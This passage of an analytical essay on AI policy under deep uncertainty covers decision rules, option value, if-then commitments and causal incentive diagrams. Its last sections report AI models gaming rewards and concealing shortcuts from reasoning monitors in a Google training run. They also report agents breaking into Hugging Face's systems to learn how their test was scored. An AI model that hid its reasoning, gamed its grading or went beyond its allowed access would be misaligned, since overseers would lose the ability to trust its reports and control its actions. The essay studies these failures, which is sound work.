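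*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing accidents and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, no existing policy covers a model that copies itself to outside servers but can't improve itself further. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a registry of such scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised. The authority could then spot gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a written plan limits their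 freedom to decide later.

Researchers have tried parts of the approach. Rich Girven reports that his team at RAND ran 52 two-hour exercises based on nine AI crisis scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours deciding how to respond. The exercises can expose gaps in people's plans, but 52 runs are too few to map the conditions under which a policy fails. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write short scenarios with and without a given policy, and measured how severe and plausible the harms seemed. Comparing policies this way takes few resources, but it measures people's impressions of stories, which vivid detail can distort. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is a more recent attempt to assess AI policies by simulation.

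The main obstacle is probably the lack of a model that people on different sides would accept. Robalino and Lempert could reject any version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of history. A similar test may be possible for the supply of AI chips or the spread of AI through businesses, where records exist. A loss of control over AI has no history to test against, so ten thousand simulations would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the program.

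### Three policies in three futures

After working out how each policy does in each future, a government still needs a rule for choosing between them. Several rules exist, and they can give different answers. In the following invented example, a government can wait, build capacity (by training inspectors and testing AI models, for instance), or restrict the development of advanced AI. AI may plateau, advance fast and safely, or advance fast and unsafely. The numbers show how good each result would be:

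| Policy | Plateau | Fast and safe | Fast and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 100 | −100 |
| Build capacity | 8 | 95 | −40 |
| Restrict | 0 | 40 | −10 |

Maximin, the rule Tokson applied to AI, compares policies only by their worst results. These are −100 for waiting, −40 for capacity and −10 for restriction, so a government that follows maximin will restrict.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best that any available policy could have achieved in the same future. The shortfall is called regret. If AI turns out to be fast and safe, for example, a government that restricted it gets 40 when it could have had 100, a regret of 60. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

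| Policy | Regret: plateau | Regret: fast and safe | Regret: fast and unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

By this rule, the government should build capacity. Doing so is close to the best policy in all three futures, though it isn't the best in any of them.

Expected value requires probabilities. Suppose the unsafe future has a 1% chance and the other two have 49.5% each. The expected values are then about 53.5 for waiting, 50.6 for capacity and 19.7 for restriction, so the government should wait. The three rules lead to three different policies from the same table.

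Climate researchers use minimax regret on a much larger scale. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes how others have applied it to climate policy and to investment in agricultural research. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 models of climate and the economy from the published literature, calculates the best policy under each, and tests each policy in all the models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret counts as the most robust. As the title indicates, robustness favors cutting emissions faster. The study combines two of the rules, using expected value for uncertain numbers within each model, where probabilities are easier to defend, and regret for the disagreement between models.

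### Break-even probabilities

Expected value is also useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because analysts can work out how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. Let p be the chance of the unsafe future, and assume that the other two are equally likely. Waiting is worth 10 or 100 in those two futures, an average of 55. The averages for capacity and restriction are 51.5 and 20. The expected values are therefore:

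- Wait: 55(1 − p) − 100p = 55 − 155p
- Build capacity: 51.5(1 − p) − 40p = 51.5 − 91.5p
- Restrict: 20(1 − p) − 10p = 20 − 30p

Waiting and building capacity are equally good when 55 − 155p = 51.5 − 91.5p, which gives p = 3.5/63.5, or about 5.5%. Building capacity and restricting are equally good when 51.5 − 91.5p = 20 − 30p, which gives p = 31.5/61.5, or about 51%. The government should wait if the chance of the unsafe future is below about 5.5%, build capacity if it is between about 5.5% and 51%, and restrict if it is above about 51%.

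A legislator who thinks the chance is 10% and another who thinks it is 45% disagree a great deal about AI, but both should vote for capacity. They only need to agree that the chance lies somewhere in that range, which is much easier than agreeing on a number. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such estimates are too unreliable for policy, since an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three may still be good enough.

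The assumption that a plateau and fast, safe progress are equally likely affects the result. If a plateau is the only alternative to the unsafe future, capacity is the best choice when the probability of the unsafe future is between about 3% and 21%. If fast, safe progress is the only alternative, the range is about 8% to 65%. Capacity is therefore the best choice for anyone who puts that probability between about 8% and 21%, however likely they think a plateau is.

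Break-even points don't settle every dispute. If the unsafe future meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median forecast was about 2%, should wait, while the AI experts, whose median was 12%, should build capacity. But both groups would know that their disagreement affects the decision, and they would only need to settle whether the chance is above 5.5%.

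### Objections and replies

One objection is that the conclusions depend almost entirely on the payoffs, which are invented. Someone who has extinction in mind might multiply every payoff in the unsafe column by 100, which lowers the break-even points to about 0.06% and 1%. A person who puts the risk at 2% would then favor restriction instead of waiting. Capacity also looks good only under the assumption that it prevents most of the harm. If its payoff in the unsafe future were −90 instead of −40, it would be the best policy only when the risk is between about 26% and 28%, and minimax regret would favor restriction.

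This is a serious problem when people disagree about values, and no calculation will remove it. When they disagree about how well a policy works, analysts can find a break-even point for its effectiveness too. If the unsafe future has a 10% chance, capacity is better than waiting as long as it improves the result there from −100 to at least about −68. Inspectors and tests would therefore have to prevent roughly a third of the harm. People can look for evidence of whether this is achievable in fields such as aviation or nuclear power, though the answer for AI will remain uncertain.

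The list of futures influences the choice of policy just as much. Suppose someone adds a future in which a dictatorship takes the lead in AI if democracies restrict it, with payoffs of 50 for waiting, 40 for capacity and −150 for restriction. Restriction now has the worst result in the table, so a government that follows maximin should build capacity. Anyone who controls the list can therefore control the outcome. The best safeguard is to let opponents add the futures they fear most, and then publish the list. An opponent of restriction would have to say what catastrophe it might cause and how bad that would be, which is more useful than a general warning about unintended consequences.

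Maximin's more basic defect is that it ignores everything except the worst result. If restriction's payoff in the fast and safe future fell from 40 to −9, wiping out all the benefits of AI, maximin would still rank it first, because its worst result would still be −10. Defenders can answer that this caution makes sense against an enemy who will exploit the weakest point in any plan. That may apply to a hostile AI system or a rival state, but not to whether AI will plateau. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to each policy's best result and the rest to its worst. In the original table, capacity ranks first if the best result gets between about 35% and 92% of the weight. The compromise still ignores every result between the best and the worst, and somebody has to choose the weight.

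Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody should choose can change which of the other options comes first. Suppose a legislator proposes a worldwide ban on advanced AI, with payoffs of −30, −60 and 30. The ban's largest regret is 160, so it comes last. But it raises the best available result in the unsafe future from −10 to 30, which adds 40 to every other option's regret there. The largest regret for capacity rises from 30 to 70, while restriction's stays at 60, so under this rule the government should switch from capacity to restriction. This is like a diner who orders fish instead of chicken, hears that the kitchen also has steak, and changes the order to chicken.

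Defenders of the rule reply that a feasible ban is relevant because it shows how much better a government could do in the unsafe future, and restriction comes closer to that than capacity does. They say a ban that isn't feasible doesn't belong in the table. This is reasonable, but it means that a dispute about whether a ban is feasible could decide a vote between two other policies.

Fixed standards avoid this problem. A government might require a policy to score at least −50 in every future and at least 50 if AI is fast and safe. In the original table, only capacity passes, and proposing a ban doesn't change that. The government still has to defend its standards, but those are political choices that voters can understand.

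Finally, no simulation can include a factor that nobody thought of. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures rather than one disaster. Simulations can handle this to some extent, because varying 30 unknowns at once produces combinations that no writer would have imagined. Robalino and Lempert's search for counterexamples was thorough within their model, but it could not find any outside it.

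Planners can partly get around this by starting from the plan instead of the future. They list everything that must be true for the plan to work and ask what they would do if each condition failed. A law that relies on audits, for instance, assumes that auditors can get access to the models. Auditors could lose that access because of a war, a court ruling, a company's move abroad or something nobody has imagined. A government can prepare for the loss without knowing what will cause it, provided it has noticed that the law depends on access.

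## Keeping options open while waiting to learn

A government can often leave part of a policy choice until it knows more, even though comparing policies across many futures can make it look as if everything must be settled today. Being able to choose later has value, and economists have worked out when it is worth giving something up to keep that ability.

### What an option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced to environmental economics the idea that keeping options open has value while waiting to learn, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Their standard case is a tract of wild land that someone may develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land will be. Waiting lets the decision-maker use what is learned in the meantime to choose whether to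 develop. An analyst who compares only average benefits misses this advantage. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts had made that mistake.

Suppose an irreversible step has a 90% chance of yielding 10 and a 10% chance of yielding −50. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, so taking it now is better than never taking it. Now suppose that waiting costs 1 and has a chance r of revealing which result the step would bring. If the answer arrives, the decision maker takes the step only when it is good, which is worth 9 on average. If no answer arrives, the step is still worth 4. The value of waiting is therefore

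9r + 4(1 − r) − 1 = 3 + 5r

Waiting is better than acting now when r is above 0.2.

The result depends on the step being hard to undo. If someone could reverse a bad outcome and lose only 5 instead of 50, acting now would be worth 8.5, more than waiting could be worth even if the answer were certain to arrive. The result also depends on learning something during the wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

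Under deep uncertainty, people will also dispute the 10%. If the chance of the bad result is 5%, waiting is the better choice only when r is above 0.4, and if the chance is below 2%, waiting is never better. The OECD chapter argues that delay may at least teach people something about the probabilities. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

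### Delaying AI or delaying the rules

People use the argument for keeping options open to support both delaying AI and delaying AI regulation. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains why environmental policy has the same problem. A power company that has installed scrubbers can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

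The case for delaying AI is strongest for open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, and weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. The case for delaying a law is likewise stronger for a ban that would force companies to close than for a reporting rule with an expiry date.

Delaying a law has an extra cost, because developers keep building whatever might do the damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a loss of 50 unless a law prevents it, and that the law costs 3, which nobody can recover. Passing the law now costs 3, and never passing it costs 5 on average. A government that waits will find out whether it needs the law, unless the harm comes first. Let h be the chance that the harm comes first, if AI is in fact dangerous. The average cost of waiting is then

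0.1 × (50h + 3(1 − h)) = 0.3 + 4.7h

Waiting is better than passing the law now if h is below about 57%. For a lighter law that costs 1, the threshold is about 18%. So a government can reasonably pass a cheap law now and hold back an expensive one. Anyone who agrees with Irving that the key disputes won't be settled in time should set h high and see little point in waiting for evidence before regulating.

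### An economic model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be hard to abandon even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

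Society learns whether a new technology is dangerous by watching, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In one numerical example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. That chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up later. Under this plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

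Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly has two explanations. First, they assume that damage is proportional to the technology's power, so when a technology grows faster, its danger also grows faster. Second, when future gains are very large, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the result to cases where the damage is large.

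Without government intervention, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but it would need very detailed information about the damage. A simpler measure is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

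The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations and depend heavily on the inputs. The example assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one. With that and the other inputs, the model's formula implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the right values.

A more important assumption is that society learns equally fast no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, delaying adoption also delays discovery, and it makes sense to start early wherever stopping is easy. The model also covers only adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them, so slower adoption would not have prevented the attack.

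### Radical optionality

In this model, society only waits for information, but a government can also pay to learn sooner. In the first example above, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the value of waiting from 3.5 to 5.5. Without that change, the better choice is to act at once, which is worth 4, so the change is worth up to 1.5.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock turned this idea into a strategy in *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026. They want governments to avoid burdensome rules for now and build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes clear that they must. They make four assumptions:

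1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
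4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Many of their measures are process regulation, such as reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that reporting can take very little work. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Other measures would strengthen the government itself. It would test models, hire more experts than it currently needs, and keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. It would also set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing models.

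Winter and Bullock want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold, for example, would have been out of date within months of the veto, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for that model's base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also oppose blanket bans on state AI laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to replace the state laws soon, or to lift the ban if it proved to be a mistake.

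The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

That doesn't follow without some estimate of how much the measure would help. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and a $10 billion program has a 5% chance of working. If success raises the odds of a good transition by one percentage point, the program is worth $50 billion. At a hundredth of a point, it is worth only $500 million, and the government should spend the money on something else. Effort and political capital are scarcer than money, since a legislature can pass only so many AI bills. But the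 US government spends so little on testing AI (about a tenth of what Britain spends, by their account) that it could probably spend several times more before this objection mattered.

Winter and Bullock reject both laissez-faire and strict precaution. They have some sympathy for laissez-faire and think that overregulation of nuclear power did great harm. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and they expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be just as significant. An unprepared government that suddenly discovers these uses is likely to regulate harshly and badly.

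Like Sunstein, they object that the strong precautionary principle ignores the harm regulation can do, and add that authoritarian states would continue their research. They also doubt that governments can write good rules for a technology before it exists. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. To deal with home taping, Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in limits on copying, but people were soon copying music on personal computers, and the law became mostly obsolete.

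One failed law doesn't show that early rules usually fail. The early American limits on ozone-destroying spray cans worked well. The 1992 law regulated a particular machine, so its failure is better evidence against rules tied to one design than against early rules in general.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment makes a named safeguard compulsory once a model has a named capability. This lets a government or company choose the safeguard early but wait to apply it until the capability appears. Skeptics give up little by accepting such a commitment if they are right that the capability will never appear. But someone must decide when a model has the capability, and that decision depends on how the commitment is worded.

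Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, 2026, it published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it announced in a filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

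Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's threshold covers speed-ups that the company observes or expects. If it had covered only observed speed-ups, Anthropic could probably have said on November 10 that it hadn't met the threshold.

Developers can notice a change too late to prepare for it. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its data on the pace of progress lag, so it might not notice a large acceleration until after it has happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also acknowledged it hadn't always noticed past accelerations promptly. If progress doubles in speed, the data take four months to show it, and a safeguard takes another six months to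 build, the safeguard will be ready ten months after the change. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in twenty months at the old rate.

A trigger based on expectation can work in time, but it relies on the judgment of the forecaster, which here is the company that the safeguard would restrain. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that its argument about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument included a survey of how people used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was so small. In November, Anthropic used its forecast to declare the threshold met, although this was the less convenient conclusion for the company. An outside evaluator with access to the data would make it easier to trust a conclusion that the threshold had not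 been met.

The policy's threshold, as quoted by Infobae, refers to acceleration "attributable" to AI. A company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would not meet that threshold, even though everyone else would have just as little time to adapt.

### Resilience

Winter and Bullock mainly want governments to be able to make good decisions about AI later. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on limiting the damage when something goes wrong. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Some of their measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, including protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. Others, such as promoting open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan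 and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

That advice is hard to follow with open models, because a government that changes its mind can stop only new releases. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They write that society should use that time to strengthen its defenses. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better, which would make attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

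Resilience also affects how long it is worth waiting. If better defenses cut the loss in the first example from 50 to 15, acting now is worth 7.5, and waiting is better only if r is above two-thirds. People who want to deploy AI quickly therefore have good reason to pay for defenses. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case to countries that see AI as a race. He argues that a country that develops advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead, because the long-run outcome depends on the benefit left after the damage.

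The two strategies overlap a good deal. Both include transparency rules, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. People can support these measures without thinking that AI is normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't risk slowing down its own defenses.

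### Objections to keeping options open

Capacity may arrive too late. Winter and Bullock say that it takes years to build, while Amodei feared dangerous swarms of AI agents within a year. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't say what evidence would show this. An if-then commitment that specified the evidence would make their strategy stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal has a similar problem. They write that the US federal government is not known for the kind of coordination that resilience requires, and that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support.

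A company can also rewrite a trigger as it approaches it. In its November filings, Anthropic said it was considering changes to its policy to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. That would presumably make the policy stricter, but Anthropic could loosen it in the same way. It has an incentive to do so. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A trigger set by statute would be harder to weaken but also harder to update, which was the problem with SB 1047's $100 million threshold. As a compromise, the law could let an agency tighten a trigger immediately but require public notice and a delay before loosening it.

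Waiting also favors whoever gains from the present course. While a government trains inspectors, AI companies sign up customers, hire lobbyists and become harder to regulate. Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on those companies, so critics may suspect that optionality amounts to leaving the companies alone and keeping better records. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can support these measures and keep campaigning for more. They can, but legislators who have just passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI. Whether the critics are right depends mostly on how much becomes irreversible in the meantime. Chatbot sales probably wouldn't close off many choices within a few years, but AI systems designing their successors might.

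Finally, governments may misuse the powers they build up. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because of this risk. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one of the government's measures to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one.

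Narayanan and Kapoor give an older example, in which the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. So people can sometimes undo a bad restriction, though a government with advanced AI might be harder to resist. The risk of being stuck with a bad restriction is smaller with an agency that can only test models and publish the results than with one that can shut companies down. However, the weaker agency will need new powers from the legislature if it ever finds a model that nobody should release, and the legislature may take months to grant them.

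## Reading an AI system's incentives from a causal diagram

An agency that tests AI models has to decide which behavior to look for. For systems that don't exist yet, it has no past frequencies or agreed forecasts to go by. It can start instead from incentive analysis, which predicts what an actor will do from what the actor gains or loses by each action. For example, a chess program has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen, and anyone who knows the rules can work this out without seeing the code. Carey, Langlois and colleagues wrote in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that such analysis lets people "(imperfectly)" predict an agent's behavior, provided the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt, Carey and colleagues gave exact rules for reading incentives off a graph in *Agent Incentives* (2021).

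### The parts of a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decision, the things connected with it, and the agent's goal. It has three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes are the choices the agent makes.
- Chance nodes are facts about the world that the agent doesn't choose directly. (Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes.)
- Utility nodes are the quantities the agent tries to maximize. No arrows leave them.

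An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the node the arrow comes from before it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to polarize the user in order to make the clicks more predictable. The arrows are:

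- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The choice of posts is the decision, the clicks are the utility, and the rest are chance nodes. A complete model would also need a formula for how each node depends on the ones before it, and probabilities for outside influences. With those, we could calculate the optimal policy, the rule for choosing posts that gets the most clicks on average. The diagram alone shows which incentives are possible. It "admits" an incentive if at least one set of formulas and probabilities that fits the arrows would create it.

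### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts and prove a test for each. In these tests, a directed path is a route that follows the arrows.

| Concept | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe the variable before deciding? | Add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable must still be informative about the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations. |
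| Response incentive | Would a change in the variable change the decision under every optimal policy? | Delete the arrows from observations that tell the agent nothing useful. A directed path must still run from the variable to the decision. |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set the variable itself? | After the same deletion, a directed path must run from the variable to the utility. |
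| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent gain by using its decision to influence the variable? | A directed path must run from the decision through the variable to the utility. |

A variable is uninformative about the utility if every route between them is blocked. Information can pass along a chain of arrows (A → B → C) or from a common cause (A ← B → C) unless the agent knows B, which blocks the route. A common effect (A → B ← C) lets information through only if the agent knows B or something that B affects. For example, fires and burnt toast are unrelated, but both can set off a smoke alarm. If the alarm is ringing and you find burnt toast, a fire becomes less likely.

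In the recommendation example, the tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system's model of them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later opinions | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |

The system would benefit from knowing the user's original opinions, because they affect later opinions and therefore clicks. It responds to them through its model of the user. It would also benefit from changing them, but it can't alter past opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. Carey and colleagues give a similar example from chess, where a program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. A path does run from posts through later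 opinions to clicks, so the system may get more clicks by changing what the user thinks. Value of information doesn't apply to later opinions or clicks, since the system can't observe the results of a decision before making it.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive isolates the part of the gain that passes through the variable. Suppose the best policy shows polarizing posts and gets 12 clicks per 100 posts. Now imagine that the user sees the same posts but holds the opinions that neutral posts would have produced. If the clicks fall to 9, the change in opinion was worth 3 clicks, and the system has an incentive to cause it. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

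E[U with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[U]

where X is the variable, U is the utility, and both averages take the agent's observations as given. If the clicks had stayed at 12, the posts might still polarize the user, but only as a side effect, which this definition ignores.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so no path to the reward runs through them. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data include people whom earlier posts have influenced, the path returns. The designers could avoid this by training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

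A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, or the reverse, as the paper's other example shows. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects their education and therefore their grade. By assumption, gender has no effect on grades. Once the predictor has the high school, race adds no information about the grade, so it has no value of information. But race does have a response incentive, because changing it could change the school and therefore the prediction. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive and gives race value of information. Knowing an applicant's race would now improve the prediction, and the predictor would use it if other data happened to reveal it.

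Whether an incentive is good depends on the variable. The university wants no response incentive on race, while the operators of an AI system want the system to have one on the shutdown button.

### What a missing path rules out

If the required path is missing, the incentive can't exist under any formulas or probabilities that fit the diagram, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, opinions might have almost no effect on clicks, or polarizing posts might drive away as many clicks as they attract. Everitt and colleagues note that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The results also don't give the probability of any behavior.

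This can still narrow a disagreement. One person might think there is a 5% chance that the original recommender would learn to polarize its users, and another might say 60%. If both accept the diagram's arrows, they can agree that the redesigned system has no incentive to do so, without settling how strongly posts change opinions or opinions affect clicks. They still disagree about the original system, and the diagram only shows which two effects they would need to measure.

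### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how the method applies to a current AI system. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning.

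Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

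A simple diagram has one decision, the model's whole response, which includes both what it writes and what it does. Two paths lead from it:

- response → shortcut taken → task score
- response → shortcut mentioned → penalty

The utility is the task score minus the penalty. No arrow runs from "shortcut taken" to the penalty, because the penalty depended on the reasoning. Both chance nodes admit an instrumental control incentive, but the penalty affects only the incentive to mention shortcuts. Some invented numbers show the result. Let honest work score 0.6 and a shortcut 1, and let the penalty be 0.5:

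| Behavior | No penalty | Penalty on mentions | Penalty on every shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, an AI system gets the same reward whether or not it mentions taking a shortcut. If the penalty applies only to shortcuts it mentions, its best choice is to take the shortcut and not mention it. Honest work is the best choice only if the penalty applies to every shortcut, which requires detecting the ones the system doesn't mention.

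If the penalty caused the silence, deleting the arrow from "shortcut mentioned" to "penalty" should prevent the silence. Google's report has a comparison close to this. In a similar run without "thought visibility", mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. One pair of small runs isn't much evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the diagram.

The 61% is not a fall in the number of openly mentioned shortcuts. If that number had fallen by 61% while the silent share rose to 36.4%, the total would have dropped by about 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in signs of hacking. Suppose instead that the total also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which about 11 were silent, there would be 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, so someone who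 monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving.

The simple diagram leaves out an arrow that could reverse the result. Models often use written reasoning to work things out, so a shortcut they don't write about may be harder to carry out. If a silent shortcut in the example worked only half the time and otherwise scored nothing, its average score would be 0.5. Honest work would then be the best choice, and the penalty would reduce shortcuts. Hiding shortcuts apparently did little harm to performance in Google's run, but it may do more on harder tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, says that Google's new model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

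*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warned of this kind of failure in advance, arguing that developers who punish the power-seeking they observe could end up rewarding a model for seeking power discreetly. The timing matters because it is easy to draw a diagram that fits a result one already knows.

In report passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, but it does use their findings to fix flaws in its training environments. This leaves a longer path from what the model writes to how it is scored. The model mentions a shortcut, staff read about it and fix the flaw, and later attempts to use the shortcut score lower. Mowshowitz thinks some kind of indirect pressure may be one reason models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

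The diagram also suggests that knowing whether the penalty covers its reasoning has value of information for a model, because that fact affects the reward. OpenAI has seen its models reason more about feedback and oversight during training, which it calls "metagaming" and considers harmless in itself and useful for a broad range of tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also apparently wanted to learn how their test was scored. Information about grading has value in almost any diagram where a grade is the utility, so developers could have expected some interest in it, but they could not have predicted from the diagram that the agents would break into another company's systems to get it.

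### Instrumental convergence

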